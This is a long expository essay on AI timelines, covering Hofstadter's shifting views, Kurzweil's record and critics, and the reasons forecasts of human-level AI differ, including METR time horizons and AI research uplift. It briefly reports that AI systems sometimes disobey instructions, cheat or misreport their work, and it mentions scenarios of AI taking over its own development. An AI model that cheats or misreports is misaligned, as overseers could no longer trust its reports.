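| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| About 1960, as he recalled in 2023 | Hundreds of years before machines come near the human mind |
| About 1993 | Chose 2493 for an essay on machine successors |
| A few years later | Changed the year to 2093 |
| 2018 | Machines that think and translate admirably are "extremely far away" |
| 2023 | Machines may overtake people in five years, or twenty, or he has no idea |
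| 2025 | Wondered about changing the essay's year to 2033 |
| 2026 | A machine with a real "I", perhaps by 2033 |

The two dates are not forecasts of the same event, and a year in a title is hardly a forecast. But in changing 2493 to 2093, Hofstadter shortened his sense of how far off this future was by four hundred years. He did so in the 1990s, long before anyone had built a large language model.

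### Did language models refute the strange loop?

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, argued that events had overtaken both Hofstadter's timetable and an idea Aaronson took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Like many readers, he had come away from the book thinking that the secret of intelligence, and so of AI, would have a lot to do with self-reference. He wrote that by 2026 engineers had built systems that outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, without needing to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training.

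The systems can still talk about themselves and about Gödel's theorem, which they learned to do from the same training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics. Aaronson compares this with ordinary computers, which need no special part to run a program on a copy of its own code, because they can run any program. He thinks the old idea that did turn out to be right was that intelligence is largely prediction, and that predicting well means finding short descriptions of the data.

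Language models contain a loop of a kind. To produce a word, GPT-3 passes the text so far through 96 layers of artificial neurons, always in the same direction. The new word then joins the text and the process runs again. Hofstadter said in 2023 that he would never have thought deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel only one way, and that this showed how naive he had been. Some of his readers answered that feeding each word back in supplies the missing loop. Aaronson counts this as feedback but not as self-reference, and Hofstadter's own theory supports him. Hofstadter argues in *I Am a Strange Loop* that a video camera pointed at the screen showing its output makes a feedback loop but not a self, because the camera has no symbols.

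Aaronson concedes that a strange loop might emerge in a language model without anyone designing it, and that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never said engineers would have to build one in. He doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about the models. But there is now some evidence of behavior close to what Hofstadter meant by jumping out of the system. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had rewarded mainly for correct answers began to stop in the middle of a problem and re-examine its own steps, though it hadn't been taught to.

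Later that year Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted patterns of activity representing particular concepts inside the company's models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, but this means its reports about itself sometimes depend on what is happening inside it. Alexis Hunt cautioned in a comment on Aaronson's post that models can easily make up accounts of their own thinking, but added that people may do so too.

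So Aaronson is right about the engineering. Nobody had to understand selves, or build one, to get a machine that converses well and solves hard problems, though the 1979 chess passage implies that they would have to. Aaronson wants this idea, that convincing conversational intelligence needs explicit self-reference, discarded like geocentrism and phlogiston. But the main claim of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was about how a self arises, and Aaronson's argument doesn't settle that. He writes that consciousness remains extremely mysterious, and that Hofstadter could still be right that self-reference has something to do with it.

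### New evidence, an old fear or an abandoned theory?

The simplest explanation of the reversal is that Hofstadter saw new evidence. The dates fit, since GPT-4 came out in the year between his scepticism about GPT-3 and his alarm. Language models had also begun to solve the kind of analogies he had built his career on. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on a range of analogy problems, including letter puzzles in the style of Copycat. Martha Lewis and Mitchell replied in 2024 that the models did much worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, while people still did well. Even so, GPT-3 did far better than Hofstadter's theory would have suggested, though no one had programmed it to make analogies.

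Hofstadter's fear is much older than the new evidence, so that evidence can't explain it. He was already terrified at Google in 2014, when no program could hold a sensible conversation. He had talked about the fear in his lectures on Emmy, and the 2008 interview and the end of the 2018 article showed how much he hoped that the machines would fail. But he hadn't said before 2023 that they might succeed within a few years.

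Hofstadter changed his estimate of how hard it is to make a mind, but kept his theory of what a mind is. He told the podcast interviewer that perhaps the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. But in 2025 he told Horgan that *I Am a Strange Loop* contains the essence of an explanation of consciousness, and his 2026 paper depends on the same belief that a mind is a pattern that any suitable material could carry. That belief is why the new systems frighten him. Someone who thought minds needed biology could watch a chatbot improve without worrying that it had a mind.

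Hofstadter's response to the models' mistakes suggests that evidence moves him. He wrote in 2026 that their blunders reawaken his doubt that they have concepts at all, and that this doubt is "a huge relief to me". If he had simply surrendered to an old fear, he would have explained the blunders away. Mitchell has seen many of the same systems and mistakes, and she is less impressed by the systems. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she explained why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do and called for better ways to measure what it can do. She and Hofstadter agree on much of the evidence, so they disagree mostly about how much a bad mistake should count against a good answer, and how long the models will keep making such mistakes.

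Hofstadter's change of mind deserves some weight because he had spent decades hoping that the conclusion he reached was false. It is good evidence that "centuries away" was wrong, but poor evidence for 2033, because he has no model of progress to support that year and told his interviewer that he had no way of knowing. In 1979 he was confident but wrong about what a chess champion would need, because he judged the difficulty of a task by how deep it felt to him. He now judges how close machine minds are in much the same way, by how impressive and frightening he finds the latest systems.

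## Why is Kurzweil honoured by some experts and dismissed by others?

Much of the disagreement about Kurzweil is between praise for his inventions and criticism of his forecasts. His honours are mostly for machines he built before 1990, while his critics mostly attack what he has written since then about brains, bodies and the future. Some experts would accept both descriptions in the headline of Fortune's May 2007 profile, "The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth". In his critique for IEEE Spectrum, John Rennie wrote that Kurzweil's genius was "beyond dispute", but also that most of his predictions "border on the unfalsifiable".

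### What he built

In the early 1970s, computers could read only a few typefaces. Kurzweil wrote software that could read any ordinary font, but he had no particular use in mind until, according to SUCCESS's *Ray Kurzweil*, he sat next to a blind man on a plane and realised how little printed matter existed in Braille. His team combined the software with a flatbed scanner and a synthetic voice, and in 1976 he presented a machine that read printed pages aloud. The singer Stevie Wonder bought an early one and later complained to him that electronic keyboards didn't sound like real instruments, which led to Kurzweil's 1984 synthesizer. Another of his companies released a speech recognition program in 1987.

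Kurzweil has received several honours for his inventions. President Clinton awarded him the National Medal of Technology for 1999. MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) notes that he won the $500,000 Lemelson-MIT Prize in 2001 for his reading technology. The National Academy of Engineering elected him the same year, and the National Inventors Hall of Fame added him in 2002.

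Admirers sometimes exaggerate this already strong record. SUCCESS credits him with the technology that first gave computers a voice, but researchers at Bell Labs had made a computer sing in 1961. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, from his business partner Peter Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, claims that musicians couldn't tell Kurzweil's synthesizer from a grand piano in blind tests. Kurzweil's press material made a similar claim, but reviewers who tried the comparison questioned it.

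Diamandis introduced Kurzweil to Google's co-founder Larry Page, who hired him in December 2012 to help computers understand language. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, a promotional biography, credits his team with a 2017 paper on Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, and with a part in LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model. The LaMDA paper has about sixty authors, including Kurzweil, and the model used the transformer, a network design that another group at Google had published in 2017. His job shows that Page thought highly of him, but it is weak evidence for the theory of the brain that he had just published in *How to Create a Mind* (2012).

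In October 2025 Kurzweil received an alumni award from MIT, where a dean called him "one of the most prolific thinkers of our time". According to MIT, he has held a position at Google "in recent years" and is now chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics company he co-founded. *Cientista prevê que humanos poderão parar de envelhecer a partir de 2032*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Correio do Estado, still calls him Google's director of engineering.

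### Dates that stayed put, and one that didn't

Some people respect Kurzweil as a forecaster because he has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029 since 1999, while other forecasters have moved their dates closer to his. Hofstadter, for example, shortened his estimate from centuries to perhaps a decade.

The economist John Quiggin is less impressed. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he thinks anticipated nearly all the claims now being made about AI. He added the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". But Kurzweil's dates for AI haven't kept moving back as fusion's do in the joke. His singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away in 2026.

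But keeping a date steady is a virtue only if the evidence supports it. Kurzweil has kept 2045 even while his figure for how much intelligence will grow by then has varied a thousandfold. His forecast for ageing, however, has slipped by about twenty years. In 2001 he expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. At MIT in 2025 he put a similar milestone, "longevity escape velocity", at roughly 2032, when medical progress would add a full year of life for each year a person lives through.

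### What the critics object to

Ageing is also the subject on which scientists most often accuse Kurzweil of leaving his own field. Life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country has risen by about three months a year since 1840, and his forecast requires progress several times faster. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who study human lifespan, reported that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. Kurzweil expects AI to break this trend, partly by replacing trials on patients with simulated ones. But a simulation can only be as good as the biology it is based on, and critics accuse him of underestimating that biology. PZ Myers made much the same complaint about his forecasts for the brain.

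Some engineers have been wary too. Ta Nea's *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, reports that colleagues at the National Academy of Engineering kept their distance in February 2008, when Kurzweil spoke in Boston about thinking machines and robots in the bloodstream. But that month an academy committee that included Kurzweil published a list of fourteen great challenges for engineers, and one was a goal he shared, to reverse-engineer the brain, though the committee set no deadline for it.

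The second complaint is that his predictions are imprecise. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* reprints parts of an old interview in which Kurzweil said that most software would be intelligent by the end of the decade, "but it won't necessarily be called AI". TechRadar admires how well the interview has aged. But if software counts as intelligent even when nobody calls it that, it is hard to see how anyone could have proved him wrong in 2000.

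The third is money. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach executives and students about fast-moving technologies. By Rennie's account, nine days there cost $15,000 in 2010 and a ten-week course cost $25,000. Kurzweil and the doctor Terry Grossman wrote two books on how to live long enough to live forever and started a company that sells food supplements. Kurzweil has also run a hedge fund. In 2025 his robotics company was in talks to raise $100 million at a valuation of about $500 million, according to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil founds robotics startup* in the newsletter Superintelligence, which cites Reuters.

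These interests give readers a reason to check his self-assessment, but they don't show that he is insincere. He published his main forecasts years before Singularity University opened. But he now has less to lose from being wrong. When Kurzweil began forecasting to time his own products, a wrong date could lose him money. A speaker or school owner loses little if a prediction fails twenty years later, and an exciting prediction helps attract audiences and students.

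Diamandis's newsletter is a good example of how this works, although he was mainly selling his own book. In early 2026 he offered five hours with Kurzweil at MIT to a hundred people, each of whom had to buy a hundred copies, so a full room would have meant 10,000 sales. The headline gave Kurzweil's accuracy as 86 per cent. The article attributed this figure to Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions and mentioned no one else's.

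### Pinker, Lanier and Dennett

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He listed jet packs, domed cities and other futures from his childhood that never arrived, and added that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". The list is a fair warning, but it leaves out imagined futures that did arrive, such as video calls and trips to the Moon. Processing power also turned out to be more useful than he suggested, because the same basic kind of language model got much better as developers trained larger versions on more text.

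Pinker has partly revised his view of AI's ability with language, but not his view of the singularity. In a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson, he argued that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept, so no amount of computing could produce it. A year later he said he was impressed that ChatGPT could write sensible prose without the explicit facts and goals one might have thought it needed.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism" in an essay in 2000. He pointed out that software was getting slower and more bloated as chips improved, so faster hardware need not lead to intelligent machines. That argument is weaker now, because developers train their best systems instead of writing every rule by hand. Lanier also objects on moral grounds. In 2013 he said that embracing the singularity would be "a celebration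 of bad data and bad politics", because people who think technology develops by itself stop holding anyone responsible for it. This objection doesn't depend on how well chatbots perform, and in 2023 he was still arguing that people should treat AI as a tool made from other people's work.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had contributed an essay to Kurzweil's first book, wrote in 2015 that the singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend". He thought it was possible, but that the idea distracted people from the nearer danger of handing decisions to machines that couldn't understand them. By 2023, the year before he died, he was much more alarmed about AI and wanted governments to outlaw "counterfeit people", programs that pass as human. He hadn't changed his mind as much as Hofstadter had, because his new fear was close to his old one: a program doesn't have to be superintelligent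 to deceive someone.

### A religion in technical dress?

Kurzweil invites the comparison with religion. When the maker of a documentary about him asked whether God exists, he answered, "I would say, not yet." Infobae's *Raymond Kurzweil, tecnólogo estadounidense* (2026) calls this a declaration of secular faith, in which God comes at the end of history instead of the beginning. It traces his hatred of death to the loss of his father, a musician. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", and he expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe.

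In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray wrote about Victorian scholars who sought messages from the dead, and about Bolsheviks who preserved Lenin's body and dreamed of defeating death. He placed Kurzweil in the same tradition, among people who use science to escape the scientific conclusion that humans are animals and die.

Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family, studied at a Bible college and lost her faith, then became absorbed in Kurzweil's 1999 book. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she describes realising that it had given her back Christianity's promises of resurrection and eternal life. She also found a possible route by which Christian ideas reached transhumanism. The Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected minds to merge at a final "Omega Point", and his friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism"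 for the idea that humanity should use science to go beyond its present limits.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once held many of these views, are more concerned with politics. In a 2024 article they grouped singularitarianism with six related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, and traced all seven back to twentieth-century eugenics. Huxley is part of that history, since he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres fear that people who expect a machine to bring paradise will excuse great harm to people living now.

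In his 2005 book, Kurzweil accepts that there are similarities to religion, but says he didn't go looking for a substitute for faith. He says he studied technology trends to time his inventions, and only later saw where they led. In his view, being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith. He weakens this defence a few pages later, in a conversation with Bill Gates. Gates says that Kurzweil's optimism is almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil replies that "we need a new religion".

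The comparison helps to explain why the idea moves people so deeply, and why some stay loyal to it when particular predictions fail. It doesn't show that the forecast is false. Witnesses also used the language of the Apocalypse to describe the first nuclear explosions, which were real. Whether a forecast about 2029 comes true depends on what engineers manage to build by then, whatever the forecaster hopes for, and Kurzweil has bet money on his forecast under rules that allow him to lose.

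The critics do have a point about Kurzweil's evidence, which is strongest for his claims about computing per dollar and weakest for those about nanobots in the brain, the end of ageing and the copying of minds. Readers should be most careful with these weaker claims because they offer eternal life, which makes them attractive to believe.

### A movement that gave away its name

In 2006 Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute ran it every year until 2012, and not all of its speakers were believers. Hofstadter spoke at the first summit. The speakers at the last one included Pinker, four years after his "pixie dust" remark, and Stuart Armstrong, who explained how unreliable predictions of AI had been.

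The institute then sold the Summit and the name to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This separated two groups that had always disagreed about the outcome. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and flourish, and he told his audience at MIT that "we are not doomed to fail" at controlling the risks. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone unless somebody first works out how to make it safe.

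Meanwhile, academics were arguing about whether the subject was respectable. David Chalmers published a long philosophical analysis of the singularity in 2010, and a journal later printed more than twenty replies. Eden and his colleagues ran conference sessions on the singularity in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, then invited supporters and critics to write for a book, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), which followed each essay with a short rebuttal. In his 2016 report, Eden complained that opponents were still trying to make the debate seem illegitimate instead of answering the arguments. Some called the idea the "rapture of the nerds", and others attacked the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, which serious authors had carefully rejected.

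Eden is right that a joke about the rapture isn't an argument. He also reports that nobody at his conference sessions thought the risks of AI should be ignored, but this is weak evidence, because researchers who would ignore them had no reason to attend.

The most influential writers on AI risk dealt with the problem by dropping the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom complained that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura", and he relied on surveys of experts instead of Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini suspect that he reintroduced the old ideas through these surveys, since about 68 per cent of the respondents came from the pollsters' own conferences. That worry about the sample is reasonable, but the pollsters also asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and the median answer among those who replied was 2050, so conference-goers can't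 account for the whole result. Fisher and Severini have a stronger case against Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who avoids the label in his 2023 book but still treats exponential progress as more or less unstoppable.

The statistician David Donoho thinks Kurzweil won the argument by default. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he wrote that Kurzweil's audacity had planted the idea firmly in the minds of intellectuals, and that critics had never spread their own account as widely. The second claim is only half right, because Pinker, Lanier, Dennett, Gray and Paul Allen all published their objections. But they mostly explained what wouldn't happen, and none of them offered a date that people could remember. Donoho gives the date of Kurzweil's singularity as around 2030. The people who build AI systems have since started using the word again. According to The Decoder, Demis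 Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

### The 2024 book and the press since then

*The Singularity Is Nearer* came out in June 2024, nineteen months after ChatGPT. Reviewers and reporters found its forecast of human-level AI much easier to accept than they would have in 2005. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize that year, told *The New York Times* that the prediction no longer looked so silly. The reviewers and reporters found Kurzweil's other predictions as strange as ever. Mediafax quotes *The Washington Post* as marvelling that he was somehow still excited about merging with machines. PC Gamer credited him with foreseeing some of the course of AI, under a headline that mocked his plans to live forever and resurrect the dead.

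Newspapers have since treated Kurzweil more kindly, but often carelessly. Ta Nea reported in May 2026 that events seemed to be confirming his 2029 forecast "with mathematical precision", but described his law of accelerating returns as a doubling every two decades, which is many times slower than he claims. Darren Orf's *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted, acknowledges that not all of his predictions come true. But it says he argued in 1999 that human-level AI would need a trillion operations a second. His estimate was 20,000 times higher, and a supercomputer had already passed a trillion by 1997. RIA Novosti's headline said that a "genius scientist" had named the exact date of the end of humanity, although in the article Kurzweil looks forward to that date.

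The 86 per cent figure also still circulates. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* calls it a "claimed" rate, but praises the "unsettling accuracy" of his forecasts for the 2020s and describes all 147 predictions as quantifiable, though many were too vaguely worded for that. Some smaller outlets were more careful. The Hungarian site ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) said that 2045 is a forecast, not an established fact, and that 2029 will be Kurzweil's first serious test. Correio do Estado made the same point about ageing.

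### Has esteem followed accuracy?

The table sets Kurzweil's reputation beside what anyone had measured at the time.

| When | What people thought of him | Scores for his forecasts by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | National honours for his inventions | None |
| 2005 | Bill Gates calls him the best person he knows at predicting the future of AI | None; the first predictions in the 1999 book were not due until 2009 |
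| 2008 | Pinker sees no reason to believe in a singularity | None |
| 2012 | Google hires him | His own 86 per cent; about half right in Armstrong's small random sample |
| 2013–2020 | He keeps his job and his audience | 30 to 42 per cent for 2009, then 24 per cent for 2019, from volunteers |
| 2023–2026 | Hinton's concession, the MIT award, admiring press | No comparable new scoring |

Kurzweil's reputation hasn't followed his accuracy. If it had, it should have fallen when his predictions were scored in 2013 and again in 2020. Instead it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although nobody had rescored the old predictions. His critics haven't followed the scores either. Pinker and Gates reached opposite verdicts on him before any scores existed.

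The recent rise in Kurzweil's reputation isn't unreasonable, though. The volunteers weighted all his predictions equally, even one about computer cables, but most people care far more about whether machines will soon match human beings. Someone who thought his 2029 date absurd in 1999, and has watched AI since 2022, should think better of him now. But he has earned that credit only for his forecasts about AI. In 2026 his admirers were also extending it to his predictions of an escape from ageing by 2032, on which he has already missed one deadline, and of robots in the brain, for which he has nothing to show yet.

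## Why do informed people still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive?

In 2026, people who follow AI closely gave dates for human-level AI ranging from 2027 to the end of the century. Kurzweil still says 2029. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. The group now revises its dates every few months, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate forecasts from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

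Three other forecasts combine many people's answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools the guesses of nearly two thousand users. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a standing panel. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the latest results.

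| Forecaster | When | Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Since 1999 | 2029 | A machine matches people, shown by a hard Turing test |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | "Automated coder": an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | The same |
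| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | The same, if nobody slows development down |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 | One system passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test and a video game |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | July 2026 | October 2032 | A harder list, including a two-hour Turing test and putting together a model car |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Asked December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
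| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | AI beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

The earliest dates have since moved again. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The update followed a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

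Two of the forecasts in the table have conditions that are easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of existing before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it will. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This happens around 2057, because the conditional forecast is 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The estimate is rough, since medians from different people don't combine exactly, but it is about seven years later than the headline date.

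The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government or the companies themselves slow development, the project's dates could pass without the forecast being wrong. This is a fair way to separate engineering from politics, but it will make the forecast harder to score.

### How much of the gap is definition?

AI Impacts asks researchers about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some when machines, without help, will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest survey, the median answer was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio.

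An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore can't sensibly be later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used the same two questions and found a gap of 69 years, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people picture specific jobs, such as surgeon or priest, when asked about occupations, but think of "every task" only in the abstract.

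*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rightly attributes the gap to wording. But it describes the first question as covering "most human professions", a far lower bar than every task. Newspaper readers are unlikely to keep these definitions apart if specialists can confuse them in print.

So a change of wording moved the date by more than twice the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the experts' 2050. Forecasters may still disagree, but a survey's median date is too imprecise to make it worth arguing over whether the "real" figure is 2042 or 2050.

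Forecasters also disagree because they define human-level AI differently. Kokotajlo's automated coder need not be able to plan a court case or manage a hospital ward. His group has a later milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is closer to what the Forecasting Research Institute asks about. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers that defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. In that poll, 22.3 per cent said AGI already existed.

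Readers of the AI Futures Project complained that its definition is too vague to check, because no company will ever have to choose between firing all its engineers and giving up AI. Lifland accepted the weakness and asked for a better idea. One reader suggested using the point when a company spends as much on AI as on its programmers' pay, which could at least be checked in its accounts.

Some of the spread in forecasts also reflects each expert's own uncertainty rather than disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half the variation in forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to differences between experts and the other half to uncertainty within each expert's forecast. Someone who answers "2050" may think 2035 quite possible, and so overlap a good deal with someone who answers "2035".

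### Will the tasks keep getting longer?

METR's time horizon has done more than any other measure to shorten forecasts. METR gives an AI system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person. AI systems usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Task length here is the time a person needs, used as a measure of difficulty, rather than the time the AI system runs.

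For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) = log₂ 125 ≈ 7 doublings

Seven doublings from April 2026 would take 28 months at one every four months, which is close to the recent pace, and end in August 2028. At one every seven months, the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would take 49 months and end in May 2030. Two people who agree on the starting point and the target can therefore differ by nearly two years because they give the recent data different weight.

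METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, because paying skilled people to work on a test problem for days is expensive, and METR had to estimate many of the longest times. When a system succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near the end of the data or beyond it, and a few lucky successes can change the estimate a lot. The 16-hour figure is a sign that the test has become too easy, and it is not precise enough to be the starting point for a forecast.

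A 50 per cent success rate also leaves out most of what an employer cares about. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row, and each has an even chance of success, everything goes right about once in a thousand attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's curve has roughly the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

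where t is the task's length, h the 50 per cent horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls. With h at 16 hours, the 80 per cent figure makes b about 0.84. On that curve the horizon at 95 per cent is half an hour, and at 99 per cent it is about four minutes. These last two are extrapolations, but they explain how a system can finish two days' work in one case and spoil a simple errand in the next.

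Reaching a working year takes 9.3 doublings from the 80 per cent horizon, instead of 7. That would happen in May 2029 at the fast pace and September 2031 at the slow one.

Small choices of this kind add up in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project, Lifland traced most of the gap between their forecasts to two numbers. In Kokotajlo's model the horizon doubles every 4 months, and in Lifland's every 4.5, which moves the arrival of the automated coder from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thinks a coder needs an 80 per cent horizon of one year, while Lifland thinks it needs 125 years, because big software projects take many people many years. That difference moves the date to December 2029.

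The second change adds another factor of 125, or about seven doublings, which would take about 31 months at Lifland's pace. The date moves by only 14 months because the model assumes that growth speeds up, partly through AI's help with research. Anyone who doubts that assumption would add back most of the remaining 17 months or so.

Sceptics can point out that trends stop. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled AI's history as a series of S-curves. They concluded that the present wave moved fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. But they counted notable AI systems and research papers rather than measuring what the systems can do, and their data ended in 2023, so even the 2024 peak was an extrapolation. Fisher and Severini cite an earlier S-curve forecast that proved too low. In 2005 Theodore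 Modis, an old opponent of Kurzweil, predicted that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90.

A better objection is that there is no single trend in the length of tasks AI can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, on software jobs that need few new ideas and that a computer can easily check, AIs will by the end of 2026 succeed half the time at tasks that take people years or even decades, but 90 per cent of the time only at tasks that take hours or days. An AI can try these jobs repeatedly because a computer can check each attempt. Much human work can't be checked this way, and progress there could be far slower.

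A forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will help decide between the two sides. The panel's experts gave even odds that an AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and its superforecasters said 2028. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was an hour and a half, so the experts were allowing a year and a half or more for each doubling. Within three weeks METR had added Mythos Preview at just over three hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by the autumn of 2026 at the fast pace and early 2027 at the slow one. If a system gets there by the end of 2027, the experts were too cautious, at least about software; otherwise, the trend has broken.

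### Does AI speed up AI research enough to matter?

The forecasts in the 2020s all depend on AI helping to build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives practical reasons to expect this soon: AI research is done almost entirely on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best and would gain most from automating. The paper also reports that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misreport what they did, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

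In August the AI Futures Project began basing forecasts on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. For the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

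The weak point is the first number, the uplift in August 2026. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at a factor of about 4. A METR study of developers found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The table changes only the uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

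| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings of the gain needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

People who disagree by a factor of four about how useful AI is today will still predict dates for human-level AI within three years of each other if they accept that its usefulness doubles steadily. Sceptics should therefore question the assumption of steady doubling, which rests mostly on employees' impressions of their own productivity.

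Skeptics can also ask whether faster coding means faster research. Suppose programming takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it 20 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 of its old time, so research goes 1.9 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names two things that could fill the rest of the time: managing unclear goals and waiting a long time to learn whether a new method improved a model. Believers reply that AI will take over those parts too. It may, but judging which experiment is worth running is a different skill from writing the code for it.

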